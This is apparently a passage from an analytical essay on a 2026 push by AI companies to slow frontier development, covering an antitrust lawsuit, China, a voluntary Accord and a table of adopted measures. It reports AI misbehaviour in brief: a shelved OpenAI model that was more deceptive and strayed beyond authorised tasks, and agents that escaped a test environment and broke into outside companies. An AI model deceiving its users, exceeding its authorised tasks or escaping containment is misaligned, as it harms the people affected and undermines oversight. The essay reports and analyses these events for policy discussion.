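Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, even if they mean well. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to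 allow talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

One company can slow down on its own, or a government can impose the same limit on everyone. Neither option requires an agreement between rivals, so both carry less legal risk than the jointly negotiated framework in the September letter, unless the government takes part in that framework.

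The lawsuit could discourage restraint even if it fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies facing intermediate levels of danger can end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Public statements can create an expectation of restraint, but executives have a reason to say less if such statements lead to lawsuits.

### The risk of losing to China

Amodei acknowledges that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait would delay progress by about four months. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink by between a third and two thirds.

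Rivals might not be able to agree on limits while methods are changing. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The essay supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. Tighter controls might preserve the lead during a slowdown, but they would give China less reason to cooperate.

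The US and Chinese governments have taken a small step toward cooperation. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline wouldn't limit what either country develops, but it could help them respond if something went wrong.

### Can voluntary promises work?

The Accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Gan finds that it would not slow the race even if companies kept to it, because each would still gain as much from going faster. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

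The best argument for voluntary terms is that they can lead to stronger ones. The White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine. An audit regime that companies already run would be easier to put into law than one that existed only on paper.

Amodei also thinks that voluntary action spreads through recruitment. New employees at Anthropic sometimes tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. Amodei says that once a few people have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false impression of its importance. Recruitment should work better for spreading practices that are easy to adopt than for spreading a delay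 that could lose a company its place in the race.

### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI showed restraint on its own the day before the Accord. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

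Rivals kept releasing models. The Chinese developer Moonshot brought out Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. Moonshot did show some restraint by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Anthropic later paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, but there is no clear sign that it was responding to OpenAI.

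OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after a fairly short delay. The company reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

This episode shows that a company can cancel a release over a safety test result, even during intense competition. It is weaker evidence that a company will act against its own interests. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold this one back. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a developer from using the model in its own research, which is the use that Amodei's proposed wait would restrict.

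OpenAI had released the original Astra despite its poor monitorability. It may have treated GPT-6.1 Astra differently because that model clearly failed the company's alignment standards, while the company had published no specific limit for monitorability. Another possible reason is that customers notice a disobedient model much sooner than one that is hard to monitor.

### Did the transition create the political opening?

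There are good reasons to credit the transition. The July letter is about automated AI development, and Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He was worried about this before the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he proposed mandatory tests for several dangers, including automated research.

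The incident seems to have mattered more for Altman. On 21 July, a week before employees published their letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster progress, later said the world might have to pace AI development.

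Public pressure probably played a smaller part at first. In mid-October, a month after Amodei's call, Hiscott and Hendrycks covered the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI. The executives' own warnings caused some of the public concern. According to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, the pledges made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington aware of possible risks, and also worried some startup customers.

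The arrival of reasoning models also brought rapid progress, but the heads of the leading companies did not jointly call for a slowdown then. In 2026 they had both a new method and an alarming incident. This suggests that a transition alone isn't enough to prompt such a call, though by 2026 AI was also more capable and was speeding up its own development.

The transition appears to have given developers a reason to want limits, and the incident prompted them to act that summer. The two are hard to separate completely, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from the same progress that made AI useful for research. Either way, the opportunity arose because leaders became more worried about where the method could lead, and not through the mechanism in the economic models, where a new method is easier to redirect because nobody has invested much in it.

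### What was in force by December 2026

The table separates measures that companies had adopted from those that people had only proposed.

| Measure | Who it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controls and audits under the Accord | Six companies | Signed, but voluntary |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic | Working with the company |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic | Adopted as an experiment |
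| Later start to pretraining the next model | Anthropic | Moved from November to January or later |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Anthropic | In force until misuse filters improve |
| Alignment and monitorability checks on major new algorithms | Anthropic | Begun |
| Safety framework covering a model's whole life | OpenAI | Published on 18 November |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Companies at or near the frontier | Proposed for legislation |
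| Joint limit on speed | Leading developers | Under discussion |
| Shared ban on latent reasoning | Leading developers | Not agreed |

Anthropic's delay to pretraining is probably the biggest sacrifice among these measures, because six weeks is a large part of a lead that may be only a few months long. The company used the time to strengthen its security, finding and fixing more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

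Investors didn't seem to mind at first. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how long investors would tolerate a slowdown.

A joint limit on speed would be harder to arrange. The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman had presented three proposals the industry had discussed to OpenAI's employees, and it expected the company to struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. Anthropic described its own measures as experiments, so it could drop them. It planned to review the pretraining delay in January and extend it if the safety and security work wasn't good enough.
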